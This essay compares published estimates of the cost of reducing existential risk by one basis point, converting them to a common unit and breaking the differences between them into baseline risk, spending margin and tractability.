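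The comparison excludes willingness to pay, so it leaves out the $100,000 per person in Jones (2025) and the $3.5 billion per basis point in one reply to Linch Zhang's forum question, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021). That second figure is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the $5,000 that a good charity spends to save one.

### From lives and careers to dollars

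Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, collected several people's funding bars and found a median of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ of existential risk per dollar. A basis point is 10⁻⁴, so it costs

10⁻⁴ ÷ (2.17 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ $460 million

Converting the models of 350 workers in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* to dollars per basis point requires a cost per career. A ten-year career at $100,000 a year costs $1 million. If one more career averts 49 microdooms, or 0.49 basis points, reducing risk by one basis point costs about $2 million. Assuming a 30-year career instead would raise that to about $6 million.

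Hazem's career calculator, from 2026, takes more steps. Hazem imagines a student who graduates in 2029 and has about 3.6 years to work before the arrival of human-level AI makes the career moot. Beginners produce less than their colleagues, so Hazem counts those years as 1.7 years of average research, against roughly 15,000 for the whole field. Each doubling of research removes 5% of a 0.75% risk. Hazem also assumes that only 30% of the student's work is additional, because someone else might have filled the job. Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is 1.7/(15,000 × ln 2) of a doubling, so the career lowers the risk by

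0.0075 × 0.05 × 1.7/(15,000 × ln 2) × 0.3 ≈ 0.018 microdooms

Hazem's published result is that the career does as much good as giving $13.6 million to global health charities. At Hazem's $4,000 per life, with 90 billion present and future people at stake, that implies 0.038 microdooms, about twice what the inputs give. The career costs $360,000 at $100,000 a year, so a basis point costs between $1 billion and $2 billion. Correcting the baseline to 25% brings this down to between $30 million and $60 million. (After the correction, Hazem endorsed the original result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.)

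Rethink Priorities (2023) modelled twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk. In nine of them, which range from conservative to merely possible, the expected reduction is 0.15 to 7.2 basis points per $1 billion. In the other three, which the organisation calls implausible, it is 55 to 567.

Two guesses from forum comments need almost no conversion. In a newsletter he quoted under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Benjamin Todd thought that reducing risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, and by the next point $100 billion or more. A commenter under *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* thought that work on slowing AI down could easily reduce risk by a basis point for $1 million.

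| Estimate | Cost per basis point | Baseline, and how the writer gives the reduction | Spending it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2021) | $20 billion | None, absolute | Last dollar, on pandemics | Ceiling |
| Greaves and MacAskill (2021) | $10 billion | 0.1%, relative | Average over a new $1 billion | Ceiling |
| Hazem (2026), as published | $1 billion to $2 billion | 0.75%, relative | One more career | Deliberately sceptical estimate |
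| Gut estimate under Zhang's question (2021) | $1 billion | None, absolute | Next few billion dollars | Best guess |
| Grilo (2024) | $460 million | None, absolute | Mostly marginal | Median of funding bars |
| Lifland's reading of 80,000 Hours (2022) | $300 million | 10%, relative | Average over a new $3 billion | Rough best guess |
| Guesses about a $50 billion fund (2021) | $154 million | 10%, absolute | Last $2 billion | Best guess, used as a bar |
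| Rethink Priorities (2023), nine scenarios | $140 million to $6.7 billion | None, absolute | Average over a new $100 million | Scenarios |
| Zhang (2021) | $100 million to $1 billion | None, absolute | Marginal | Funding bar |
| Todd (2021) | $100 million, then $1 billion or more | 16%, absolute | Each of the next two percentage points | Rough guess |
| Long-Term Future Fund answer (2021) | $34 million to $340 million | None, absolute | Donations to one small fund | Worked backwards |
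| Hazem (2026), corrected baseline | $30 million to $60 million | 25%, relative | One more career | Same estimate, corrected |
| NunoSempere (posted 2026, written years earlier) | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | None, absolute | Average over the field's past | Rough range |
| LessWrong estimate (April 2026) | $5 million | None, treated as absolute | Average over five years | Central case |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) | $2 million | Above 20%, absolute | One more career | Very simple model |
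| Comment on slowing AI (2023) | $1 million | None, absolute | Marginal | Opinion |

The prices range from $1 million to $20 billion, a factor of 20,000. Converting them to a common unit has made them comparable but hasn't narrowed that range.

### Ceilings, bars and guesses

The top two prices are ceilings, so anyone who reads the table as a survey of opinion should ignore both rows.

A funding bar isn't an opinion about the cost either. One reader made this objection to Lifland's essay, which used Zhang's bar as an estimate of what reducing existential risk costs. If somebody proposed that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommend only charities that save a life for $500, that wouldn't show that any such charity exists.

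NunoSempere calculated two compatible thresholds for the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point, and they differ by a factor of about 600. A funder should enthusiastically fund a project at the lower one, about $5.4 million. It assumes that the people trying to reduce existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion, that the risk is 7% to 30%, and that they should aim to eliminate it with the money they have. The higher one, about $3 billion, is the most NunoSempere would pay. It comes from imagining a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and eliminates a catastrophe that was otherwise certain.

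By that rule, a funder should turn down a grant that costs $10 billion per basis point, yet Greaves and MacAskill use the same $10 billion to argue for spending more. The two positions are compatible because the rule sets the most a funder should pay, while Greaves and MacAskill's figure is the most the work is likely to cost.

Grilo's median is a useful summary of what people said they would fund, but it is weak evidence about prices. Grilo writes that, as far as he knows, people always guess these reductions in risk directly. The sixteen rows also provide much less evidence than sixteen independent estimates would, because some of the guesses depend on each other. The Long-Term Future Fund answer restates a remark by Todd, and NunoSempere mentions an unpublished set of estimates whose author worked backwards from Zhang's.

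Copying also introduces errors. NunoSempere quotes default settings from a Rethink Priorities model in which $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%, and converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the price should be $133 million to $333 million, about 83 times higher. (If the 0.6% is a share of the risk, the price is higher still.)

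A single estimate can produce very different costs, depending on how its author summarises the uncertainty. NunoSempere simulated what it costs the AI safety community to reduce risk by a basis point, and got a median of $27 million but a mean of $94 billion. The mean is so high because the community achieved almost nothing in a few simulations, which made the cost per basis point extremely high. Averaging the basis points per dollar instead, then converting back to a cost, gives $7.4 million. All three figures are correct summaries of the same simulation, though the highest is nearly 13,000 times the lowest. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should use the $7.4 million.

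Prices that assume success can be similarly misleading. In one of Rethink Priorities' scenarios, a successful project reduces risk by about 100 basis points per $1 billion, or $10 million per basis point. But the project has only a 20% chance of having any effect, and if it has one, there is a 45% chance that it raises the risk. The expected reduction is 6.9 basis points per $1 billion, or $145 million per basis point.

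### Splitting a gap into factors

Let r be the baseline risk, e the share of that risk that an average dollar removes, and m the ratio of average to marginal cost-effectiveness. (Leave m at 1 for a figure that describes an average.) The cost of a basis point is then

0.0001 × m/(r × e)

Dividing the cost in estimate A by the cost in estimate B gives

(r_B/r_A) × (e_B/e_A) × (m_A/m_B)

So the gap between two prices is the product of three ratios. The logarithms of these ratios add up to the logarithm of the gap, which lets us calculate each ratio's share of it. In base 10, a factor of 100 counts as 2 and a factor of 10 as 1.

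Greaves and MacAskill's $10 billion is 33 times Lifland's $300 million. Both figures are averages over new spending, so m is 1 in each.

| Source of the gap | Greaves and MacAskill | Lifland | Factor in the price | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 2.00 |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% per $1 billion | 1% per $3 billion | 1/3 | −0.48 |
| Total | $10 billion | $300 million | 33 | 1.52 |

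The baseline accounts for more than the whole gap. With the same baseline, Greaves and MacAskill's price would be a third of Lifland's.

Even that factor of three is partly due to programme size, since a $3 billion programme runs further into diminishing returns than a $1 billion one. By the earlier rough count, the field had spent about $175 million by the end of 2020. If risk reduction grows logarithmically with total spending from there, Lifland's programme would remove 0.66% of the risk with its first $1 billion and 0.34% with the other $2 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's 1% for $1 billion is then only 1.5 times Lifland's figure for the same spending, though they called theirs a minimum.

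Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% reflects their caution, so the factor of 100 between these writers' figures doesn't measure how much they disagree about the risk. But when two people sincerely hold different baselines, they disagree about the world, and that is probably their most important disagreement, even if they can both accept a claim about "1% of the risk."

### Two careers, 970 times apart

The margin matters more in the next comparison, between Hazem's original figure (worked out from the inputs) and the figure from *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*. Both figures are for one additional career and assume logarithmic returns.

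| Source of the gap | *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | Hazem | Factor in the price | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 0.75% | 27 | 1.43 |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling the field's work | 6% | 5% | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| The newcomer's share of the field's work | 1/350 | 1/8,800 | 25 | 1.40 |
| Share of that work that is additional | 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| Cost of the career | $1 million | $360,000 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
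| Total | $2 million | $2 billion | 970 | 2.99 |

(The 6% comes from the logarithmic curve for 350 workers, on which each doubling of the workforce removes 1.2 percentage points of a risk taken here as exactly 20%.)

The two estimates nearly agree on how much doubling the field would achieve, which seems the most like a question about AI safety research itself. Almost half the gap, on a logarithmic scale, comes from a citation error in the baseline. Almost all the rest comes from the newcomer's position on the curve. Hazem's student joins a larger field, works for less than four years, and is a beginner for most of that time.

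Correcting the baseline to 25% reduces the gap from 970 to 29. The remaining gap depends on the size of the field, the length of a career and the chance that somebody else would have done the job, and very little on whether safety research works. Researchers could learn more about the first three.

The near-agreement on doublings is less impressive than it looks, however, because neither writer measured anything. (Hazem's 5% apparently comes from the comment on doublings under *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*.)

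Adjusting for the margin can also widen a gap. NunoSempere's median of $27 million per basis point is 13 times the $2 million from *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, but it is an average over the field's past, while the $2 million is for the next career. The average in the microdoom models is 286 microdooms per worker, or $350,000 per basis point, and NunoSempere's figure is 76 times that.

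These two writers framed their estimates differently, which hid most of their disagreement. NunoSempere credits the whole community with lowering existential risk by at most 2 percentage points, while the other writer assumes 10.

### A gap that framing doesn't explain

Rethink Priorities and the commenter who put the cost of slowing AI at $1 million per basis point both give absolute reductions in risk from new spending. The cheapest of the nine scenarios that Rethink Priorities doesn't call implausible costs about $139 million per basis point, so the estimates differ by a factor of at least 139.

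Some of the gap may come from the chance of failure. The Rethink Priorities scenario gives the project a 90% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 90% chance that the effect is good. If the project were certain to work, the price would fall to about $100 million. The commenter may also assume a much higher baseline risk, but even a baseline of 100% would be only six times Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential risks. If Rethink Priorities had roughly Ord's figure in mind and the commenter thinks catastrophe is certain, the estimates still differ by a factor of about 17.

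That gap must reflect a disagreement about what the money would achieve. The commenter thinks work on slowing AI is "woefully neglected", so the best opportunities may still be available. Rethink Priorities puts even its implausible scenarios at $1.8 million to $18 million per basis point, which is more than the commenter's price. Rewording either claim won't settle this, but a costed proposal for slowing AI might help.

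### How far the spread shrinks

Four of the AI estimates contain enough information to adjust for both the baseline and the margin. The next table first puts all four on a baseline of 10%, keeping each estimate's relative effect per dollar. It then removes differences in field size, programme size and replaceability by calculating the share of the risk that doubling the field's work would remove.

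| Estimate | Cost per basis point, own baseline | Cost per basis point, 10% baseline | Share of the risk removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | $10 billion | $100 million | 0.36% |
| Hazem | $2 billion | $147 million | 5% |
| Lifland | $300 million | $300 million | 0.24% |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | $2 million | $4 million | 6% |
| Highest divided by lowest | About 4,900 | 73 | 25 |

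For Greaves and MacAskill and for Lifland, the last column assumes logarithmic returns and $175 million of earlier spending. A square-root curve gives similar results, 0.44% and 0.21%, for a doubling from $500 million. The microdoom models double the number of workers, which isn't quite the same as doubling the total work done.

Using a common baseline risk of 10% shrinks the spread by a factor of 67, but partly by assuming away real disagreement about the risk. Estimates from the experts whom 80,000 Hours describes range from 0.5% to well over 50%, so sincere differences about the baseline can change the price of a basis point by a factor of more than 100. The common baseline resolves only the differences that came from deliberate caution or from Hazem's error.

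The remaining factor of 25 is a disagreement about tractability, or how much difference more work would make. It too depends on a few uncertain numbers. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.36% is a minimum, and Lifland's 0.24% depends on reading the 1% from 80,000 Hours as relative. If the 1% is instead a full percentage point, which is less likely, Lifland's figure would be about 2.4% per doubling, within a factor of three of the highest estimate.

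An estimate with a middling price can also imply an extreme view of tractability. The person who considered a $50 billion fund guessed that existential risk would be 12% with $30 billion and 10% with $50 billion. This implies that doubling the fund removes more than a fifth of the remaining risk, several times the highest share in the table. The price was still $154 million per basis point, because doubling such a large fund is expensive.

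These steps don't work for most of the other estimates. Nine of the sixteen rows in the first table have no baseline, including Zhang's bar and Grilo's median. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI safety*, a page for the general public, gives a range of $1.06 to $1,200 per life saved but doesn't specify which risk or which dollar the range refers to. If it counts only the 8 billion people alive now, the range is about $850,000 to $960 million per basis point. The page doesn't show whether that factor of 1,100 reflects different beliefs about AI, different baselines, or a mixture of average and marginal figures.

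### Rewriting a claim

The old estimate from 80,000 Hours omits nearly everything needed for a comparison. The right-hand column uses Lifland's duration, baseline and relative reading, and plausible guesses for the rest, so 80,000 Hours may have meant something different.

| What a comparable claim must state | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| The total cost and how long the spending lasts | $100 million a year | $100 million a year for 30 years |
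| What others will spend anyway | Not stated | About $50 million a year |
| Which catastrophe, and over what period | "AI risk" | Existential catastrophe from AI this century |
| The probability without and with the extra spending | "1%" | 10% and 9.9% |
| Whether the effect is average or marginal | Not stated | Average over the whole $3 billion |
| Whether it is a best guess, a bound, a target or a funding bar | Not stated | Best guess |
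| Whether it allows for failure and harm | Not stated | Yes |

The full claim would read: "If others spend about $50 million a year on AI safety, spending another $100 million a year for 30 years would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century from 10% to 9.9%. This is our best guess at the average effect of the whole $3 billion, after allowing for the chance that the work fails or does harm."

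For a reader who puts the risk at 1% and accepts the same relative effect, the two probabilities become 1% and 0.99%, and the cost of reducing the risk by one basis point rises from $300 million to $3 billion.
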